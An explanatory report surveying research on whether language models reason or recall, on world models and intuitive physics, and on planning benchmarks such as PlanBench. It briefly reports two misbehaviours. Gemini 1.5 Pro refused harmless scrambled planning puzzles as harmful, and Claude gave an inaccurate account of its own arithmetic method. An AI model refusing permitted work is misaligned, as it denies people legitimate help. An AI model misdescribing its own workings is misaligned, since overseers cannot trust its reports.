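A general procedure should also work on different inputs and produce results that can be used in different ways. To test this, the researchers swapped "France" for "China" in questions about a country's capital, language and continent. The same swap produced the right answer for China each time. Across a wider range of subjects and questions, swapping worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. In the many failed trials, the model may have used other mechanisms, or the same mechanism in a form that the method cannot read.

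Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested how much such silent calculation can do. They interrupted three reasoning models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, and asked for an answer at once. On primary-school mathematics in English and other widely used languages, accuracy was often about 20% before the models had written any reasoning. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, there were almost no early correct answers.

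The models had partly memorised the easier test, so some of their early answers came from memory. But on the hard problems, they rarely had the answer until they had written out much of their reasoning, so the written reasoning helped them reach it.

### Which documents taught the model to reason?

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's reasoning consists of solutions copied from its training text. They gave 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones to each of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They then used influence functions to rank 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer.

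| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the 500 most influential documents | Mathematical questions with the answer there |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

For the mathematical questions, the influential documents often showed a method. One task was to find the slope of a line through two points, which is the difference in height divided by the horizontal distance. One highly influential document contained a short program that calculated this for any two points. Documents that explained the method in code or mathematics were among the top 100 for all 20 slope questions with the larger model and for 16 of the 20 with the smaller one.

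A document that influenced a model's answer to one slope question also tended to influence its answers to the others, even though the numbers differed. Most factual questions showed no such overlap. The models seem to have used a shared method for slopes but drawn on separate documents for separate facts.

The 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data, so the answers might have come from rare documents outside the sample. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely because, for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, they found answers to individual steps in sampled documents that did not rank among the 500 most influential. The study also did not cover the later training on example answers, and it tested only simple problems that the models could solve reliably.

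This is evidence against Kambhampati's view that language models do "approximate retrieval", at least if retrieval means finding the answer. He could reply that the model retrieves the method, but it would still have to apply that method to numbers that the document does not contain.

### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Models don't have to do arithmetic the way textbooks teach it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models, including versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion weights. They gave the models short problems such as 226 − 68 and intervened on one neuron at a time. In the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, or about 1.5% of the neurons in each layer, were enough to produce the right answers.

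Most of these neurons followed a narrow rule. One responded to subtractions whose answer lay between 150 and 180 by slightly raising the scores of numbers in that range. If another neuron raised the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third raised those of numbers between 155 and 165, only 158 would get a boost from all three. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to simple rules of this kind and called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics". They did not find a single algorithm or a store of complete sums.

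Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated that the answer was near 92. Another group looked up the last digit of 6 plus 9, which is 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This is how people explain addition in the training text, but it isn't the method the researchers saw the model use, so a model's account of its own method is poor evidence of how it works.

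The last-digit table is memorised, but it has only 100 entries, while there are 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. A model can therefore solve most of these sums without having seen them. This method is weaker for longer numbers, because a rule for answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a seven-digit sum, whereas adding column by column works at any length.

Claude also used the same small table in unexpected places. In a citation from the journal *Polymer*, it had to predict the year of volume 36. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and the feature for adding 6 and 9 helped Claude add 36 to get 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. So the model can use a rule for one narrow calculation in different kinds of text.

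### Good predictions without the right world model

A model can also make accurate predictions with a faulty picture of the world. Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models nearly always suggested possible turns. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' directions, it contained streets that do not exist, some of them physically impossible. The models also performed badly when forced to take detours, although a driver with an accurate map could have found another route.

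The choice of training examples seems to matter. The models trained on random journeys formed better maps than those trained on efficient routes, perhaps because random journeys show more of the city. Similarly, probes recovered the board more accurately from Othello-GPT when it was trained on random games than when it was trained on championship games. But there were far fewer championship games, so that difference may come from the amount of data.

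In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict the planets' positions accurately. Newton's law of gravitation explains such orbits by a force proportional to the product of the two masses, which falls with the square of the distance between them. To test whether the model had learned anything like this, the researchers trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, then searched for a simple formula that matched its predictions. The formula looked nothing like Newton's law, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

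The model did not need Newton's law of gravitation for its original task of predicting orbits. Kepler described the shape and timing of planetary orbits decades before Newton explained them, and his rules can be used to predict where a planet will go without considering forces. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn something general enough to predict new orbits but be unable to apply it to a related physics question. It does not show that the model had stored individual orbits.

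The taxi and orbit models were small and trained on one kind of data, so their failures do not apply directly to current language models, whose training data also includes mechanics textbooks. But those failures weaken any argument, such as Hinton's, that infers a correct world model from good prediction alone.

### Why one network can hold both

A network can use a stored pattern and a general procedure at the same time. In a transformer, many components add to the scores of the possible next tokens, so a direct association between Dallas and Austin can raise the score of "Austin" alongside a procedure that first identifies Texas and then its capital. Training keeps whatever reduces the error, and two partly reliable mechanisms may reduce it more than either would alone.

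*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) compares the part of a network that memorises with the part that generalises. Stored answers take up more of the network's weights as the number of examples grows, while a general procedure takes up roughly the same amount for ten examples or ten thousand. If training penalises large weights, it therefore favours memorising when there are few examples and the procedure when there are many. Both situations occur in a language model's training data, which contains countless examples of addition but perhaps only a handful of sentences about the year a particular library opened, which no procedure could work out.

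Gurnee and colleagues separated the two kinds of processing within one model. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model now chose Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. The model had the same information for both tasks, but only the question about an author depended on the J-space.

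They then suppressed the most active J-space directions. The model could still judge the sentiment of a text, find an answer in a passage and answer multiple-choice factual questions about as well as before. On questions that required an unspoken intermediate step, its accuracy fell to near zero under the strongest suppression. It did much better on school mathematics when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the intermediate results were then written down.

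## What does internet text leave out about the physical world, and does it matter?

Internet text contains little about how hard to grip a wet glass, or how far a box can hang over the edge of a table before it falls. Othello-GPT could reconstruct the board because the lists of moves it was trained on recorded everything that happened in a game, but people write down only a small part of what happens around them. This omission matters most for robots and for judgements about touch, taste, smell and movement, and less for facts that people have described, even indirectly, such as where cities are or which colours look alike.

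### LeCun's four-year-old

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years, compares language models with a small child. As Gamble reports in *AI for the Real World*, he starts from the estimate that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye sends signals to the brain along roughly a million nerve fibres, and he assumes that each fibre carries about one byte per second. Two eyes would then deliver about 2 megabytes per second:

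16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

LeCun says this is about as much data as all the text used to pretrain a modern language model, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

LeCun's figures vary. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he used a much higher rate for the optic nerve and a smaller body of text. He used a lower rate in remarks quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*.

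| Where he gave the figures | Rate from the eyes | Child's total | Text | Time to read the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lex Fridman Podcast | 20 megabytes per second | 10¹⁵ bytes | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 170,000 years |
| Economist Writing Every Day | 1 megabyte per second | 10¹⁴ bytes | 10¹⁴ bytes | 400,000 years |
| Gamble | 2 megabytes per second | 10¹⁴ bytes | about the same | 400,000 years |

The lower rates are more plausible. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006), Koch and colleagues used recordings from guinea pig retinas to estimate that a human eye sends about 10 million bits per second, so two eyes send about 2.5 megabytes per second.

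The argument depends on which figures are used. In the 2024 version, the child has received 50 times as much data as the model, so the problem could simply be too little text. In the later versions the amounts are equal, so the argument has to be that video contains something text lacks. LeCun made this argument directly in a July 2026 talk, reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. He said that what a child sees is repetitive but full of information about gravity, motion and how objects behave.

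### What LeCun wants to build instead

LeCun wants AI systems to have world models. In a lecture described in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he defined a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the state that would follow. A robot with such a model could plan by imagining several actions and choosing the one with the best predicted result. He believes language models cannot do this, and he argues separately that their small errors accumulate as they write. He makes an exception for mathematics and programming, where he thinks reasoning is mostly manipulating symbols.

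LeCun told Gamble that he spent about ten years trying and failing to build a world model by training a network to predict the next frame of a video, just as a language model predicts the next token. A language model can give a probability to every token because it has a limited set of tokens, but there are too many possible next frames to list. If you balance a pen upright on your hand and let go, you know it will fall but not in which direction. A network that has to predict every pixel tends to average the possibilities, which produces a blurry image.

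His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns a whole video into a list of numbers and does the same for a version with parts missing. A second network, the predictor, predicts the first list from the second. Training measures the error in the predicted list rather than in the pixels, so the encoder can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the texture of a carpet that has not yet come into view. However, the encoder could produce the same list for every video, which would make the predictions perfect but useless, and much of the research on JEPA has gone into preventing this.

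LeCun left Meta and founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) to develop these ideas. The company says it aims to build world models that ignore unpredictable details and predict the consequences of actions, for use in factories, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare. It raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, although LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted that the company had no product or research results of its own at the time. The evidence about JEPA therefore comes mainly from models that LeCun and his colleagues developed at Meta.

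Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Brodsky in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* that AI has used world models since the 1950s. He also says planning is impossible with a single, uniform model, because nobody could plan a holiday by choosing 800 million muscle movements in advance. People plan at several levels, from booking a flight down to moving a finger. LeCun agrees about the levels and gives a similar example, a trip to Paris. They differ more over what a machine could learn by watching. Russell says humanity took tens of thousands of years to get from images on the retina to the equations of electromagnetism, and that he has seen nothing like this process in current neural networks.

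### Other reasons to doubt text

People leave out the obvious when they write. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme called this "reporting bias" in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). In the web text they examined, "murdered" appeared more often than "breathed" or "blinked", so counting words would give a misleading picture of how often things happen in daily life.

A language model can do better than counting mentions. A story in which a diver holds her breath makes sense only if people normally breathe, so a model can learn that people breathe from sentences that never say so. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (2020), Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi found that language models improved on raw counts for common events that people seldom mention, but exaggerated how likely very rare events were. The models they tested were much smaller than current ones.

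LeCun also cites Moravec's paradox. In the 1980s, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. LeCun says that language models can pass the bar exam, but no robot can learn to clear a table and fill the dishwasher as quickly as a ten-year-old. He adds that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours.

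Moravec's explanation was that evolution has been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. If so, a child inherits much of what it needs to see and move, and the bytes that reached its eyes in four years only partly explain its abilities. The calculation leaves out this inheritance, just as the 20-hour figure for the 17-year-old's lessons leaves out 17 years of watching things move.

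A third argument concerns meaning. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller presented it as a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), a year before "stochastic parrot" appeared in print. Two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which replies tend to follow which messages, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers in place of one islander. It manages small talk well. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus cannot help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

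This has failed as a prediction about what language models would be able to write, since current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. The octopus had read only two people's messages, while a language model has read about bears, sticks and self-defence in many books and websites. The argument about meaning is harder to test, because a sensible answer doesn't show that a model's word "bear" refers to bears as a person's does. Bender and Koller limited their claim to systems that learn from form alone. They accepted that a system might learn some meaning if its training data linked words to something else, such as pictures.

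### How much does the byte count prove?

The number of bytes a person receives is a poor measure of how much they can learn from them. A child who stares at a ceiling for an hour receives about 7 billion bytes at LeCun's rate and learns almost nothing. A railway timetable takes up only a few thousand bytes, but it would take someone days on a platform to learn the same information. Lex Fridman made a similar objection when he interviewed LeCun, suggesting that language is already a compressed form of what people know. LeCun replied that language only approximates what people perceive and imagine, and that they build things and pick them up using mental models that have little to do with words.

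The repetition in what a child sees can support either side. Each moment looks much like the one before, so the child receives far less than 10¹⁴ bytes of new information. But a learner needs some repetition, and pure noise contains nothing to learn because it never repeats. A child who has watched spoons, toys and peas fall from a high chair has seen the same regularity many times under different conditions, which may be what makes it learnable.

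People who are blind from birth are a more serious problem for the calculation, because they receive none of the visual data it counts yet reason as well as anyone else. Brodsky reports that LeCun, at a summit in Paris, said blind children get a comparable amount of data from touch. He gave no figure, and if touch can replace vision, the 10¹⁴ bytes that pass through the optic nerves cannot be essential. Blind and sighted children both act on things and find out what happens, which fits LeCun's emphasis on action better than it fits his calculation about watching.

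LeCun's conclusion is about training on text alone, but the largest developers now train on images and video too. In 2024, he called the methods for adding vision to language models "hacks", partly because developers were not training those models on video. In 2026, he objected that turning images into tokens and mixing them with text still misses most of what matters about the physical world. Tests with pictures and videos can check this claim about the training method.

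He also accepts that a system could learn from a simulated world. A language model that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message is already acting and seeing the result, but this teaches it about software rather than physical objects such as cups.

### What text conveys about the senses

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured which parts of a word's meaning a model can learn without a body. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, they compared how people and four language models rated about 4,442 words on 18 qualities. Some qualities, such as how exciting a word is, had no direct link to a particular sense. Others concerned the senses and movement, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it or through actions of the torso.

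The researchers counted how often a model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other, or better.

| Type of quality | Comparisons in which the model met the human standard |
|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or movement | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 |

All six successes on the senses and movement came from GPT-4, which had trained on images as well as text. Among the senses, the other three models differed most from people on taste, then smell. Xu and colleagues suggest that movement may be especially hard to learn because people seldom describe it, which would be an example of reporting bias.

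Training on images seems to have helped. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reported how closely the rank order of each model's ratings matched that of people's, with 1 being a perfect match. On how much people experience what a word refers to by sight, GPT-3.5 scored 0.27 and GPT-4 scored 0.76. Ratings of qualities related to vision improved most, and ratings for touch also improved. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of images.

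These models are old, and their task was to predict ratings, which is different from smelling or picking a flower. A newer study, *The Grounding Gap* (2026), repeated two cognitive science experiments in which people list the properties of concepts. It tested 21 language models, including leading ones, and found that they differed greatly and consistently from people in how they connected abstract concepts with the senses, feelings and social life.

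Text conveys more about perception than one might expect. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that in models trained only on text, the distances between representations of colour words partly matched the differences people see between the colours (*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, 2021). The match was better for warm colours than for cool ones. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained simple probes on the activations of Llama 2 and recovered the approximate latitude and longitude of places around the world (*Language Models Represent Space and Time*, 2023).

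A model can produce both results without having seen anything. People tend to mention neighbouring towns together and describe orange as close to red, so patterns in text reflect where the towns are and how similar the colours are. Studies cited by Xu and colleagues found that people born blind represent colour concepts much as sighted people do. They must have learned many of these relationships from language, though they had other senses to help them understand it.

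A system can learn which cities lie near each other and still not know how far a box can hang over a table's edge before it falls. Few people describe that distance to the millimetre, and it varies with the box and table.

### Tests of intuitive physics

Intuitive physics is the everyday understanding that lets people predict whether a tower will topple or a ball will roll off a shelf. V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta built according to LeCun's ideas, comes close to human accuracy on one test of it. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave the model about a second and a half of each computer-generated scene in a set called Physion. A probe trained on other scenes then used the model's activations to predict whether two objects would touch. The probe was right 73.2% of the time, compared with 74.2% for people.

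The model and the people did worse on different kinds of scenes. V-JEPA 2 was about 12 percentage points better than people on scenes with linked objects. It was about 12 points worse on rolling and sliding, and 10 points worse on dominoes, where the outcome depends on a chain of collisions. Li and colleagues suggest that people simulate what will happen next, while the model relies more on regularities in the visible scene.

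The evidence for this is suggestive. The model's majority verdict differed from the people's on 26.4% of scenes, while two groups of people differed on only 4.8%. But each group contained about 50 people, and a majority of 50 hides most individual disagreement, so the model looks more unusual than it would if compared with one person. If the model's mistakes had been unrelated to people's, the two would have disagreed on nearly 40% of scenes, so some scenes must have been hard for both.

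Models do worse on harder tests. IntPhys 2 uses videos of possible and impossible events to test four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their properties, move along continuous paths and do not pass through each other (*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, 2026). When Bordes and colleagues introduced it in 2025, most models scored near the 50% expected by chance, while people were almost always right.

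*Learning Intuitive Physics Requires More Than Visual Data* tested whether models would do better if their training videos were closer to a child's experience. Researchers trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, which consists of recordings from cameras that young children wore on their heads. SAYCam contains 0.01% as much data as the leading video models use, but the resulting model did about as well as those models on IntPhys 2.

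Because most models are close to chance, their similar scores may only mean that none of them learned much, so they are weak evidence for the value of the child's point of view. The researchers conclude that neither more video nor more childlike video is enough for current designs. This counts against the simplest version of LeCun's argument, in which AI systems lack what a four-year-old sees. It leaves open a version in which action matters, since a network trained on the recording makes none of the choices about where to look and what to grab that the child wearing the camera made.

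### Is the problem physics or perception?

When a model gets such a question wrong, it may have misunderstood the physics or misread the scene. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes. It tested 11 video models on pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes, such as a box just short of the point where it would tip off a table and the same box just past that point. Each model generated a video of what would happen next in each picture, and passed only if both videos showed the right outcome.

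Random guessing would succeed on 25% of the pairs. The best model, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, averaged 18.3%. A model can score below chance because it fails any pair in which it shows the box staying put both times, and because videos with an unclear outcome counted as failures. On simulated scenes, no model passed more than 5.3% of the pairs.

The researchers then moved objects in equal steps, only one of which crossed the tipping point. The video models changed their predictions about as often on that step as on the others. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a model that takes in pictures and answers in text, did much better, changing its answer on 61% of the steps that crossed the tipping point and 15% of those that did not.

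An AI agent that wrote code to measure positions in the picture came close to finding the true tipping point. When the researchers fed its measurements into a physics simulator, only 4 of 761 predictions changed, so the physics was easy once the agent had measured the scene. When they told the video models the correct outcome in advance, the best model passed 73.7% of the pairs, so it could usually generate the right outcome but could not work out from the picture which outcome was right.

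These results support LeCun's view that predicting pixels is a bad way to learn what matters in a scene. They do not show that his alternative, JEPA, works, because Luo and colleagues did not test it. A model that answers in text also beat models that specialise in video, which fits poorly with his view that language models are a dead end.

Many failures on everyday scenes also come from errors in perception. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents 522 questions about pictures and short videos, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. People answered 93.1% correctly. The best of 25 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6% correctly, and 6.6% without the pictures and videos.

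The researchers sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. In 53% of them, the model had missed or misread something visible. In 41%, it had drawn the wrong conclusion about something the picture did not show, such as an earlier event or a person's motive. Only 5% came from faulty reasoning about facts the model had right. On questions about whether something would fit or was within reach, more than half the failures came from misjudging sizes.

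Scores on the physical and spatial questions are also rising quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 26.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%, while people scored 94.9%. A gap that closes this fast probably doesn't come from a fixed limit on what such models can learn, though GPT-6 Astra still failed nearly half the questions.

Results on simple mechanics are similarly uneven. *PhysicsMind* (2026) tested models with multiple-choice questions about pictures and found accuracy from 25%, about what guessing would give, to 85%. GPT-5 scored highest of the models on levers and centres of mass, with 70% on each, but a different model scored highest on Newton's first law. The paper suggests that the models rely partly on familiar patterns. Trouble reading the pictures could also explain the unevenness, since GPT-5 could presumably state the law of the lever.

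### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Robots need control as well as perception, and data for training control is scarce. Gamble explains that the best recordings come from people operating robots remotely, so the supply depends on how many robots a company owns and how many hours skilled operators can work. The internet has plenty of videos of people doing housework, but they don't record the movements as commands a robot could follow. Skills learned on one robot arm also transfer imperfectly to another.

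Developers have tried to overcome this limitation by taking a model trained on web text and images and training it further on robot recordings. The resulting system receives camera images and an instruction, and produces movements. In 2023, Google DeepMind reported that its robot model RT-2 succeeded in 62% of trials in unfamiliar situations, including some with objects missing from its robot training data, compared with 32% for its predecessor, RT-1. Although the web contains no motor commands, it has many descriptions and pictures of objects that a robot might meet.

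Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, tested such a system in people's homes. Its 2025 paper on a model called π0.5 describes robots putting dishes in a sink and tidying bedrooms in houses that were not in the training data. Only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training showed mobile robots doing household tasks. The rest came from sources such as other robots and web images. When the researchers left out the web data, the robot became worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of object.

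LeCun's former colleagues at Meta reported in 2025 that his approach could also control a robot. They trained V-JEPA 2 further on about 62 hours of robot recordings, so that it could predict how a scene would change when an arm moved. To plan, the system predicted the results of different movements, compared them with a picture of the goal, and had the robot carry out the start of the best plan. The robot picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new surroundings in 65% to 80% of trials. The system used a world model in LeCun's sense, though the tasks were short and simple.

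Physical Intelligence reported that its robot failed in several ways during trials. It struggled with unfamiliar drawer handles and with cupboards that were physically hard to open. Sometimes its own arm blocked its view of a spill it was supposed to wipe up. At other times it lost track of its task and repeatedly opened and closed the same drawer while putting things away. More internet text might help a robot recognise a drawer handle, but learning how hard to pull it takes data from touch and movement, and keeping track of a half-finished job takes memory and planning.

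## Can current models plan?

The best current language models can work out long sequences of actions that lead from a starting state to a goal, even for newly created tasks. They do this far less efficiently than specialised planning programs, and another program has to check a plan before anyone can be sure it works. Such planning goes well beyond what Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it chose a rhyme in advance. As recently as 2023, most tests suggested that language models could barely plan at all.

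### Why recall should not be enough

In its simplest form, a planning problem has a starting state, a goal and a list of possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it is taken, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when that action is taken and the goal holds at the end.

Kambhampati argued in his 2023 column for Communications of the ACM that people credit language models with planning because they mistake knowledge about plans for planning. A model that has read about weddings can list a venue, a caterer and invitations. A workable plan must also put the steps in an order that works, such as confirming the date with the venue before printing the invitations. Kambhampati thought that models were good at supplying the knowledge, but that the reader still had to work out how the steps fit together,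 unless the task chosen was one in which they hardly affect each other.

Making a plan can require searching through an enormous number of action sequences. An ordinary language model doesn't do this search, and the time it takes depends on the length of its answer rather than the difficulty of the problem. Kambhampati concluded that the model must be rebuilding likely plans from memory, which he called "universal approximate retrieval". An approximately correct plan may be useless, because one impossible step can block every step after it.

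He also rejected three ways of improving the model's planning results. Training it on thousands of solved planning problems might raise its score, but he thought this would only turn planning into retrieval. A person who keeps giving it hints may be supplying the answer, like the questioners of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's reactions. Asking a model to criticise its own plan helps only if it can check plans better than it can make them, and he saw no reason to assume that.

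A high score can't settle whether models can plan, either. Asking job candidates why manhole covers are round may once have shown how they reason, but now it mostly shows whether they have studied lists of interview questions. Kambhampati and his colleagues therefore wanted a test where such preparation would not help.

### Three blocks in disguise

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) presents a test set that uses Blocksworld, a standard problem in planning research. In Blocksworld, a hand stacks blocks on a table. It can hold only one block at a time, and it can lift a block or put another on it only if nothing is already on top.

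Suppose block C sits on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. Doing either part first interferes with the other. Someone who puts A on B first will have to take it off again to move B, while someone who starts by putting B on C will bury A under both. The shortest plan is to move C to the table, put B on C, and then put A on B.

The scrambled version, Mystery Blocksworld, has the same rules in different words. "C is on A" becomes "C craves A". A clear block has "province", a block on the table has "planet", an empty hand is "harmony" and a block in the hand has "pain". The three-block problem now starts with C craving A, province for B and C, planet for A and B, and harmony. The goal is for A to crave B and B to crave C.

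| Step | Original plan | Scrambled plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lift C off A | Feast C from A |
| 2 | Put C on the table | Succumb C |
| 3 | Pick up B | Attack B |
| 4 | Put B on C | Overcome B from C |
| 5 | Pick up A | Attack A |
| 6 | Put A on B | Overcome A from B |

The prompt gives all the rules in the new words. For example, attacking an object requires province and planet to be true of that object, and harmony to be true. The original and renamed versions are equally easy for a classical planner, which searches through possible states using only these rules, because the names don't affect its search. A system that depends on remembered text about stacking blocks can no longer use the familiar words as cues.

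Scrambling is a harsh test, though, because people also tend to reason better about familiar things than about arbitrary symbols, and words like "attack" and "pain" are distracting. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the scrambled problems because it classed them as harmful. A model could therefore fail because it reasons badly with strange words, but it would be hard to explain success by recall.

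Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested whether the scrambled words alone explained GPT-4's failures by giving it a complete dictionary for translating them back into the original terms about blocks. It still solved only 10% of the problems, compared with about a third in their original form, so the strange words were not its only difficulty.

### From GPT-3 to the first reasoning models

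The main PlanBench set has 600 problems that involve three to five blocks and take 2 to 16 steps to solve. After seeing one worked example, an early version of GPT-3 solved 6.8% of them and GPT-4 solved 34.3%. Without an example, later models scored as follows.

| Model | Type | Blocksworld | Scrambled Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 35.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ordinary | 54.8% | 0% |
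| Llama 3.1 405B | Ordinary | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 97.8% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 97.0% | 42.6% |

In 2024, Llama 3.1 405B was the best ordinary model on the original problems, but no ordinary model solved as many as 5% of the scrambled ones, even when given an example. These results fit Kambhampati's account well.

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model released in September 2024, fits the description "approximate retriever" less well. It solved more than half of the scrambled problems. The scrambled words had been public since 2022, so Valmeekam and colleagues replaced them with random strings of letters and digits, and the model still solved 37.3%. They began to call o1 an "approximate reasoner" instead.

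They also found that o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps. Most of the problems it solved needed fewer than 28 steps. A person who had mastered the procedure would work more slowly and make more mistakes as blocks were added, but their accuracy would probably not fall so sharply.

The researchers then made 100 problems impossible by adding a goal that contradicted another, such as having C on D and D on C. The model correctly identified 27 of them as impossible and produced full plans that could not work for 54. In one case, its output included the justification that part of the goal had been true at some point during the plan.

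Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 original problems in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer. The model took 40 seconds on average and cost $42 per 100 problems. DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, came close to its scores for about $2 per 100, as Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) reported in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*

### New tasks against the best planners

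Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp ran the most thorough recent test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), which they revised in 2026 to include newer models. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the International Planning Competition, where researchers compare planning programs. The tasks are much harder than those in PlanBench. Some of the Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks and need plans of more than 1,000 steps.

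Each model received the rules and the task in a formal planning language, along with two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it could not run a search program. A validation program checked every step of its plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each task.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, while Scorpion Maidu, the best of the three classical planners, solved 234. On scrambled versions of the tasks, in which random strings replaced all the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had larger drops, from 205 to 152 and from 157 to 93. GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, solved 20 of the original tasks and none of the scrambled ones, and GPT-3.5 solved none of either.

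The overall lead of 11 tasks is too small to prove much, because each model tried each task only once. The results by domain are more informative.

| Domain | What the plan must do | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Restack blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern on floor tiles with robots | 21 | 25 | 18 |
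| Miconic | Carry passengers in a lift | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images on a planet | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes to marked squares | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | Deliver packages with several vehicles | 33 | 30 | 34 |

The model did best in domains with repetitive plans, such as Childsnack and Spanner. Its written reasoning shows one such plan in Blocksworld, where it often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from scratch. This wastes moves, but it works for any number of blocks and needs hardly any search. In Sokoban, by contrast, the player cannot pull a box, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The model solved 15 Sokoban tasks, and the planner solved 22.

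The objection that the model remembers a procedure for each famous domain is partly true. Even when every name was a random string, the model regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from the structure of the rules, but it never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

After scrambling, the model solved seven fewer tasks in each group. Its total fell from 141 to 134 in the four domains it did not recognise, and from 104 to 97 in the domains it did. If recognition explained its success, the drop should have been much larger in the domains it did not recognise. This is the best evidence that a language model can work out a plan from rules alone. The model might have recognised a domain without writing that it did, but because the names were random, it would still have had to match every rule and object to the version it remembered.

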